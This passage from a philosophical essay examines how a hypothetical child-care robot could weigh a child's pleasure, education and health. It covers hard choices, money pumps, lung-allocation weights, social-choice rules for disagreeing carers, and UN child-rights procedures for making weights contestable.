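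This could help when one option is less open to regret than the other. It would probably not help with the choice between play and the sweet, because if the designers treated pleasure and health as rival theories, the child would miss out on one of them whichever option the robot picked. The planner lets the people responsible for it rank the theories, but the parents could not rank pleasure against health.

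The designers could make play the robot's default whenever the weights conflict, which is more predictable than tossing a coin. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that a robot with such a preset preference no longer recognises the choice as hard, and that the preset can create new hard choices. Suppose the designers decide that play beats the original sweet, which rules out weights of 0.6 and above. The birthday cake that scores 10 for pleasure still beats play at any weight above 0.53, so the robot has a new hard choice that the preset doesn't cover.

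A more general default could be to take the healthier option whenever the weights conflict. But this can make the robot's preferences go round in a circle:

| Option (pleasure, education, health) | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Play (6, 5, 6) | 5.75 | 5.85 |
| Puppet show (8, 4, 4) | 6.00 | 6.80 |
| Spelling game (5, 10, 5) | 6.25 | 5.75 |

The puppet show scores higher than play under every permissible weighting, so the robot prefers the puppet show. Different weightings give different rankings of play and the spelling game, and of the spelling game and the puppet show. In both cases the robot chooses the healthier option, which is play in the first and the spelling game in the second. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, with the puppet show preferred to play, play to the spelling game, and the spelling game to the puppet show.

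A default weight, such as 0.6, can't produce circular choices. But a robot that always falls back on 0.6 acts exactly as it would if 0.6 were its only weight, so the flag would affect only what the robot tells people. That could still be useful, for instance if the robot sent the parents a list each evening of the choices that could have gone either way.

Chang recommends that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for a human. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of a delivery robot that phones its user, and note that such a robot is no longer fully autonomous. Wang points out that a self-driving car might face so many hard choices that handing them all to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the car's purpose. If a car compared paths ten times a second and flagged one comparison in a hundred as hard, it would interrupt the driver six times a minute. The child-care robot has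 more time, and most parents could cope with two or three messages in an afternoon.

It is worth asking a parent even if she finds the choice just as hard, because she can decide on her child's behalf without discovering which option is better. If she says "give her the sweet" on Tuesday, she has settled what happens on Tuesday, but the robot should not infer that she gives pleasure a weight above 0.6.

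Finally, the robot could settle on new weights itself. Wang uses the word "resolving" only for this. A person resolves a hard choice by deliberating until she has a preference, perhaps by reconsidering what she wants from life. Chang thinks people can also create a new reason by committing to an option. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that a robot lacks this authority, because its picking an option doesn't create reasons the way a person's promise does. They also doubt that designers can make such commitments in advance for everyone the robot will serve.

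Wang says that no known technology lets a machine revise its objectives as people do. Some systems modify their own rewards, but only within limits and for purposes that humans have set. He doesn't decide whether anyone should build a machine that could go further. Such a machine might be easier to hold accountable, if machines can be accountable at all, but its objectives could drift away from ours and become harder to trace. The benefit looks small for a robot deciding about sweets, because parents who want a narrower range of weights can change it themselves.

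### Choosing a policy instead of each case

People can also choose a rule once and let a machine apply it many times. The liver simulations that Wang describes, by Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, concern this kind of decision. One of the simulated rules gives most patients the score

score = severity of illness − λ × distance from the donor hospital

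and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. (The most urgent patients nearby come first under a separate rule.) The number λ is an exchange rate between illness and distance. Take a patient with a severity of 35 who is 500 miles away and one with a severity of 30 who is 100 miles away. The sicker patient comes first if λ is below 0.0125, which means that a point of severity is worth more than 80 miles.

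The researchers did not choose a value for λ. They ran each rule 20 times on records from 2010 and 2011. Policy makers can use the results to discard any rule that does worse than another on every measure, but they still have to choose among the rest.

*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a later project, on lungs, that led to a decision. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues helped a national committee choose weights for six attributes of patients. They simulated 10,000 sets of weights and trained models to predict the results of other sets, so that the committee could see what it would give up in each trade-off.

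The simulations showed that less weight on keeping organs close to the donor would mean fewer deaths on the waiting list but more travel. Once this weight fell to about 10%, extra travel prevented few further deaths. For children, an informal analysis had suggested a weight of 30%, but the simulations showed that 15–20% was enough to keep their transplant rate high. The committee proposed these weights:

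| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% |
| Being under 18 | 20% |
| Being biologically hard to match | 15% |
| Efficient placement, mainly distance | 10% |
| Having donated an organ | 5% |

The policy came into force on 9 March 2023, after a public consultation and a board vote. The researchers' simulations predicted about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list.

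The curves did not determine the weights, since somebody who didn't mind any amount of travel would have chosen a weight below 10%. Still, because the benefit levels off around that point, people with quite different views about travel could accept roughly the same weight. For urgency and survival after a transplant, however, the researchers used equal weights in their main analysis of distance because the committee had asked them to.

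This way of deciding can be very slow. Moore and Weimer (2021), in *The Geography of Life and Death*, describe an eight-year process behind the liver rules that took effect in 2020. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees transplants in the United States, then began work on a weighted score for livers. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to help rank the attributes. But the federal agency responsible for OPTN directed it to pause this work, and committee members worried about losing momentum (OPTN, 2025). In January 2026 the network's executive committee approved a new liver project by 11 votes to 0 (OPTN, 2026).

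### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri (2026; first posted December 2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that keeping a list of undominated options only postpones the problem, because the machine has to select one when it acts. Spizzirri sees three ways to select. The machine can weight the options implicitly, but that brings back the common scale the list was meant to avoid. It can break ties arbitrarily, but that gives up the claim that it follows human values. Or it can ask a person every time, but that doesn't scale, and it leaves a gap between what the person chose and what she ought to have chosen.

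Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On Spizzirri's reading, there are no right weights to find. Principles stated in words don't avoid this problem. He says that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it.

This is a good argument against the view that a list of undominated options removes the need for weights. Each option after the flag seems to fit his description, because a default weight is a weighting, a coin flip is arbitrary, and messages to parents take up people's time. The lung policy fits too, since the committee ended up with six exact weights.

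But some of these may still be acceptable. The lung committee could use a weight of 10% without believing it was uniquely correct, just as school administrators can start the day at nine o'clock without believing that 8:55 would be a mistake. Spizzirri's objection to weights works against people who present them as the true measure of human values, but is much weaker against people who say openly that they picked one permissible set because they needed a rule.

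Arbitrary picking is still partly aligned with human values. If the robot tosses a coin only when permissible weights conflict, it will always let the child play rather than give them a sweet that scores 7.5 for pleasure, because every permissible weight favours play. Human values rule out most of the bad options, and the coin decides only between the options that are left.

Human judgement doesn't scale in the case of the car that interrupts its driver six times a minute. But in the lung policy, people made the trade-offs once, and a formula now ranks the patients each time a lung becomes available, so the human work doesn't grow with the number of lungs.

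Spizzirri thinks any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world, partly because a powerful machine changes the world it acts in, and he could object to a fixed formula on those grounds. But he objects only to closed specifications, which no longer change in response to what happens, and he accepts that these are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The child-care robot is perhaps such a tool for one afternoon, but not for a whole childhood. Weights that suit a child at four may not suit the same child at nine, so parents should be able to revise them.

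### A series of permissible swaps

A robot that makes only permissible choices can still end up with a bad result. Suppose it is about to play an improved version of the usual game, one that teaches the child a little more and scores 6 on every dimension. The child asks for a sweet instead, then changes her mind and asks for the usual game.

| Swap | Permissible because |
|---|---|
| Improved play (6, 6, 6) for the sweet (9, 0, 2) | the sweet wins at weights above 0.625 |
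| The sweet (9, 0, 2) for ordinary play (6, 5, 6) | play wins at weights below 0.6 |

The child ends up with the same pleasure and health as the improved game would have given her, but one point less education. This outcome is worse at every permissible weight. If the robot tosses a coin at each swap, it will end up with ordinary play a quarter of the time.

Decision theorists call this kind of sequence a money pump, because someone could charge the robot a small fee to go from ordinary play back to improved play and then start again. They have used money pumps to argue that rational preferences must rank every pair of options. A robot with a single fixed weight avoids this money pump because no weight is both above 0.625 and below 0.6.

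One reply is that nothing forces the robot to make both swaps. If its preferences were circular, it would prefer to make every swap. Here it is allowed to swap but may also refuse. This is a fair defence of a person who can't rank the options, but it isn't enough for designers, who need to make sure the robot refuses.

The robot could also plan ahead if it knows that both offers are coming. It can compare the possible endings, see that improved play beats ordinary play at every weight, and rule out any plan that ends in ordinary play. It then has to stick to its plan, a policy known as resolute choice, because ordinary play and the sweet will look like a hard choice again when the second offer comes. This doesn't help if the child's requests come as a surprise.

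A rule that takes past choices into account deals with surprises. Such a rule could forbid the robot from accepting any option that is worse, at every permissible weight, than one it has already turned down. Once the robot has given up improved play for the sweet, it must refuse to swap the sweet for ordinary play. If it had never had the chance of improved play, it could make the swap.

As long as the robot can keep what it has, this rule never forces it to turn down an offer that is better than its current option at every weight. If something it had turned down earlier were better still, that earlier option would also beat the current one, so the robot would already have broken the rule.

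The rule lets an offer that has gone affect a choice between the same sweet and the same game. This may seem odd, but both options were permissible anyway, and the rule uses the past only to select between them. A more practical problem arises if the robot loses what it has. Suppose it gives up improved play for the sweet and then finds that the jar is empty. If the only options left are ordinary play and a biscuit that scores 8, 0 and 2, the rule forbids both, because improved play was better than either at every weight. The designers would need to add an exception for such losses. They should also clear the robot's memory of rejected offers each evening, or one rejected offer could restrict its choices for months.

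Clearing the memory creates a different problem if the scores add up from one day to the next. Suppose the robot makes these two choices:

| Day | Takes | Turns down | Permissible at weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (6, 4, 6) | (5, 8, 6) | above 0.67 |
| Tuesday | (8, 4.5, 6) | (9, 2, 6) | below 0.56 |

On Monday the robot gives up four points of education for one of pleasure, and on Tuesday it gives up one point of pleasure for only two and a half of education. If it had made the opposite choice on both days, the child would have had the same pleasure and health and 1.5 more points of education. Neither choice breaks the rule about past offers, even if the robot remembers Monday's offer, because no single option it turned down is better than what it took on Tuesday at every permissible weight.

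The robot could keep running totals and compare whole sequences of choices, but this gets complicated over a year. It would be simpler for the parents to pick one weight within the range, use it for about a month, and then review it. The robot could still run the ensemble in the background and tell them which choices were hard. Nobody would believe the chosen weight is uniquely correct, but the robot would trade education for pleasure at a consistent rate between reviews.

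## Who may set the weights

Many parents would object to a manufacturer setting the robot's weights, even if the manufacturer picked the same weights they would have picked for the month.

Sharkey and Sharkey worry about a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". A robot that can predict danger could take matches out of a child's hands, stand between her and a fire, or physically hold her back. If she were about to run into heavy traffic, it would be hard to say that the robot shouldn't stop her. But they also imagine an extreme case, in which a robot takes doughnuts from a child to prevent her from becoming obese.

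They think the problem is whether people can trust a robot's sensors and its judgement of what is dangerous. Better sensors would help with the traffic, but they wouldn't settle the doughnut case. The robot may recognise the doughnut, correctly predict its effect on the child's weight, and still have no right to take it. Under any sensible weighting, the robot would stop the child at the kerb, so it hardly matters there who chose the weights, but sensible people disagree about the doughnut. If a neighbour took it from her, her parents could reasonably be annoyed even if they had been about to take it themselves.

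### The manufacturer

The manufacturer has to put some weights in the robot before selling it, even if parents can change them later. The manufacturer can also hire child psychologists, simulate thousands of afternoons and check the weights for absurd trade-offs, which few parents could do. If the robot harms children, a regulator knows which company to go to.

But the manufacturer has never met the child, and it has a financial interest in how the weights are set. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that consumers will trust childcare robots only if children want to spend time with them, so a company may earn more by putting a high weight on pleasure. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), something similar has happened in recommender systems, where a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement, then a count of daily users, and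 finally quarterly revenue. The robot's pleasure score could also become a stand-in for revenue if engineers measured it by how long the child stays with the robot.

Laitinen and Sahlgren raise an objection that applies even to a disinterested manufacturer. They argue that robots lack normative powers, which are abilities to create reasons or duties by deciding to. A person who promises to visit on Sunday, for example, creates a duty to do so. A robot can't settle a hard choice by committing to an option, as Chang thinks people can, because it has no will of its own that others ought to respect.

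Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can set the weights for a robot in advance. In a meeting, for example, only the chairperson can preside, and nobody can make the decisions before the meeting takes place. Designers who program a robot to rank play above a sweet do exercise a kind of power, but Laitinen and Sahlgren compare it to the power of someone who designs a faulty voting machine that pre-empts the citizens' choice.

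### Delegating to a babysitter

An obvious reply is that parents often hand over such choices. A babysitter can decide whether a child may have a sweet without usurping the parents' authority, because they gave her some of it. Parents can also decide in advance, for example by leaving a note that allows one sweet after lunch. And whatever settles a choice doesn't need normative powers, such as the power to make commitments. If two parents agree to toss a coin to decide who gets up in the night, the result binds them.

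This reply answers a large part of the objection. If parents can authorise a babysitter or a coin toss to decide, they can authorise a robot that gives pleasure a weight of 0.55. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that a user's own settings can run into new hard choices, but so can the written instructions parents leave for a babysitter.

The voting machine is still a good comparison for a manufacturer that keeps its weights secret, because parents can't authorise a trade-off they don't know about. Parents usually meet a babysitter before they hire her, and they can ask her afterwards why she handed out three sweets or find somebody else the next week. Her mistakes affect one family, while a manufacturer's default might apply in 100,000 homes. So buying a robot is weak evidence that parents have delegated the choice of weights to its maker, unless they could see the weights and change them.

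### Parents, the child and the state

Parents know the child, look after her and live with the results. They already trade her pleasure against her health and education every day, and it would be odd if buying a robot took away their authority to do so.

However, parents' own convenience can influence the weights. Sharkey and Sharkey quote online reviews, which they could not authenticate, of a simple robot called Hello Kitty. One mother was pleased that it kept her 18-month-old occupied for hours while she worked, and another parent was pleased that their son no longer asked to go to the park. Parents like these might raise the weight on pleasure because giving a child a sweet keeps the child quiet. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013), which explains how to assess a child's best interests, mentions parents who have used the concept to defend their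 own interests in custody disputes.

The child has the most at stake, but a four-year-old would probably put all the weight on pleasure. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child still holds that even a very young child has the right to express her views, and that they should count for more as she matures. In its view, her parents should gradually replace direction with reminders and advice, and later with a discussion between equals.

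A robot could imitate this by averaging the parents' weight with the child's and giving the child's a larger share each year. If the parents put 0.4 on pleasure and the child puts 0.9, a 10% share for the child gives a weight of 0.45, and the robot plays. It hands over the sweet once her share exceeds 40%. But using this formula doesn't involve explaining to her why she didn't get the sweet at four, and an explanation is part of taking her views seriously.

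A public authority can protect children whose parents choose badly and hold every manufacturer to the same rules. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child expects governments to ensure that private companies also take children's interests into account. But an authority knows the least about the individual child, and the Committee notes that governments have used the idea of children's best interests to justify racist policies.

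The authority's claim to set the weights seems strongest where the danger is serious, as with traffic, and where people have to share something. The committee that chose weights for donated lungs needed a single set, because a lung that goes to one patient can't go to another. By contrast, one family can allow more sweets than its neighbours without taking any from them.

### Three carers

Even if the family should set the weights, its members may disagree. Suppose three people look after the child, and education and health again share the remaining weight equally.

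| Carer | Weight on pleasure | Total for play | Total for sweet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.00 | play |
| Father | 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.00 | play |
| Grandmother | 0.9 | 5.95 | 8.20 | sweet |
| Average | 0.63 | 5.82 | 6.07 | sweet |

The average selects the sweet, although two of the three carers would choose play. A vote or the median weight of 0.5 would select play.

A defender of averaging could say that the grandmother has the stronger preference, since she favours the sweet by 2.25 points and the parents favour play by only 0.75 each. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defends such sums by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if a group's preferences about gambles meet the usual conditions for rational choice, and the group is indifferent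 between two options whenever all its members are, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The theorem doesn't determine how much each member should count, so the family would need another set of weights for the people. It also suits the three carers less well than it may seem to, because Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each person's utility as the welfare she gets from the machine's decisions. The carers are giving opinions about what is good for someone else, and the grandmother loses nothing herself if the child plays. A weight of 0.9 makes her opinion more extreme, but that is no reason to give it more influence.

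The approach would make more sense if the robot looked after two children with different tastes, since both could gain or lose from its choices. For such cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules that maximise total welfare while limiting how much any one person or group can lose.

Averaging also rewards people for exaggerating. If the mother reports a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the average falls to 0.57 and the robot plays. The grandmother can then report 1, which brings the average back to exactly 0.6. Neither change would affect the median.

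*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) explains that a proposal for self-driving cars had the same weakness. The proposal used data from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a car should sacrifice in a crash. It would infer each person's weights from these choices and average them. The paper models a population with a majority and a minority, each of which agrees internally, and works out how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree.

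By their formulas, a minority of 25% wins about 20% of the disputes if the groups agree about half of all choices, and about 9% if they agree about only a sixth. These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. If both groups report strategically, there may be no stable outcome, and in any stable outcome the majority wins every dispute.

The grandmother does a little better than this minority. If the switching points of the disputed choices are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging honestly reported weights settles a third of those choices her way, matching her share of the three votes. Taking the median settles none her way, because the parents agree. Feffer and colleagues find the same drawback in their model, where taking the median of each weight stops individuals from gaining by exaggeration but lets the majority win every time.

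Another proposal is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and uses her weights. Nobody gains by lying about their weights, and over many draws a minority gets its way in proportion to its size. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who wasn't picked. A family could avoid the lottery by taking turns, but the robot would then trade education for pleasure at different rates on different days, which can leave the child worse off overall.

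### Voting on each choice

The carers could instead vote on every choice separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by exaggerating under rules of this kind, since only the direction of each vote counts. As long as the carers differ only about pleasure, as in the table, their majority decisions will also be consistent. But suppose that each carer puts 0.8 on a different dimension and 0.1 on each of the other two, and that the robot can offer three activities:

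| Activity | Pleasure | Education | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chase | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Story | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Gardening | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Two of the three carers prefer chase to the story, two prefer the story to gardening, and two prefer gardening to chase. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each carer's own ranking is consistent.

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, has a famous result about such conflicts. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises his theorem, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

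- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person dictates the group's ranking.

The theorem applies when the rule uses only rankings and can't compare one person's gains with another's. Averaging avoids the theorem by also using the numbers, but then somebody has to justify the comparison between people.

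If a scoring method breaks the second condition, adding options can change which of two existing options wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual way of learning a score from people's comparisons behaves, in an idealised setting, like a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it on each person's list. If the only options are play and the original sweet, play wins by 2 points to 1. If the jar also contains two slightly less tasty sweets, the original sweet wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about it or about play.

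Halpern and colleagues object that a single learned score fixes the trade-offs between values without showing how people's disagreements were resolved. No technical fact determines whether the family should average, vote or take turns. Each rule favours different people, so the choice of rule needs justification as much as the weights do.

None of these rules depends on why the carers disagree. Edelman and colleagues complain that records of preferences make disagreements about values look like differences in taste, and leave out arguments that people could answer. Perhaps the grandmother chose 0.9 because the child has been miserable since her best friend moved away. If she tells the parents this, they may raise their own weights for a few weeks, leaving less disagreement to settle by vote. Feffer and colleagues also think better voting rules won't be enough without discussion.

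### How officials weigh a child's interests

Judges and social workers also have to weigh a child's interests, and they do it without numerical weights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child lists seven elements for them to consider:

- the child's views
- her identity, including her religion and culture
- her family environment and relationships
- her care, protection and safety
- any situation of vulnerability, such as a disability or being a refugee
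- her health
- her education

The list is open-ended and has no order of priority. Pleasure isn't on it, although the Committee calls education an opportunity for "joyful activities" and counts affection as part of care.

The Committee tells decision-makers to assign a weight to each relevant element, but it gives no figures, and the weight of each element depends on the others, on the child and on the type of decision. For example, keeping a family together may conflict with protecting a child from her parents' violence. When protecting a child conflicts with giving her more freedom, her age and maturity should guide the balance. Because her abilities will change, the Committee also asks decision-makers to consider measures that they can revise later. The Committee's approach is much closer to the views of those who criticize fixed weights than to the views of those who defend a single score.

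Most of the Committee's detailed guidance is about procedure. For formal decisions, it asks officials to:

1. Hear the child's views, through a representative if necessary.
2. Have trained professionals establish the facts.
3. Decide quickly, because delays are especially bad for children, and review the decision as the child develops.
4. Involve experts in child development, from several disciplines if possible.
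5. Give the child a legal representative if a court is deciding.
6. Explain which elements were relevant, how they were weighed and, if the decision goes against the child's views, why.
7. Allow an appeal, including on the ground that some consideration received too much weight.

Two judges could follow every step and still reach different decisions. Without numbers, it is also hard to check whether a judge treats similar children alike, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepts that the flexible concept of a child's best interests leaves room for manipulation. But written reasons give people something to challenge. On appeal, it would be much easier to argue that the judge forgot the child's asthma than that a weight of 0.6 should have been 0.55.

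The Committee doesn't expect parents, guardians and teachers to follow the formal steps in everyday decisions, though those decisions should still respect the child's best interests. A robot's decision to give a child a sweet seems to belong in the same category. But a manufacturer that chooses default weights for 100,000 children is doing something more like making policy. The Committee wants governments to assess how a new policy will affect children and to publish the results, and it would be reasonable to ask the manufacturer to do the same for its default weights.

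### Weights that people can contest

A manufacturer could borrow from this procedure and keep its numbers. Parents would first need to know what the weights are. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that a transparent method of combining values lets people understand how it weights theirs. The manufacturer should give each number along with the exchange rate it implies, the meaning of a point on each scale, and the likely number of sweets in a month. Parents should also know who chose the number and how the robot combines the wishes of different carers.

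Parents need reasons as well, at least for the choices they are likely to question. The robot might tell them that it refused a sweet because the child had already eaten two. The explanation is useful only if it is true, and a machine that is good with words could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its calculation. A tester can check by deleting the two sweets from the robot's records and seeing whether it now offers one.

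Parents should also be able to adjust the weights within limits. A public authority could set minimum safety levels that no setting can lower, and the manufacturer could let parents choose any weight on pleasure from 0.3 to 0.7. Somebody still has to set those limits, but most parents who dislike the default can change it. But the family's settings may not be appropriate for everyone in the house. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that other people whose lives a robot affects should perhaps have a say. A visiting child's parents, for example, may not want this family's weights applied to her.

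Finally, objections must reach somebody who can change the outcome. Parents can reverse the robot's decision in a minute if it puts the doughnut on a high shelf and messages them, but not if it has thrown the doughnut away or held the child back by force. The child needs a way to object too, especially if her complaint is about her parents' settings. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that children should know about review procedures and be able to use them directly, and that a child who disagrees with her representative should be able to ask for a separate representative. A small child at home could have a button that calls her grandmother.

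Keeping these records could compromise a child's privacy. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that a robot could record her entire life and pass on to her parents things she told it in confidence. The robot could instead keep only the options, their scores and a short reason for each disputed choice. Her parents could then check how it weighs pleasure against health without reading her conversations.
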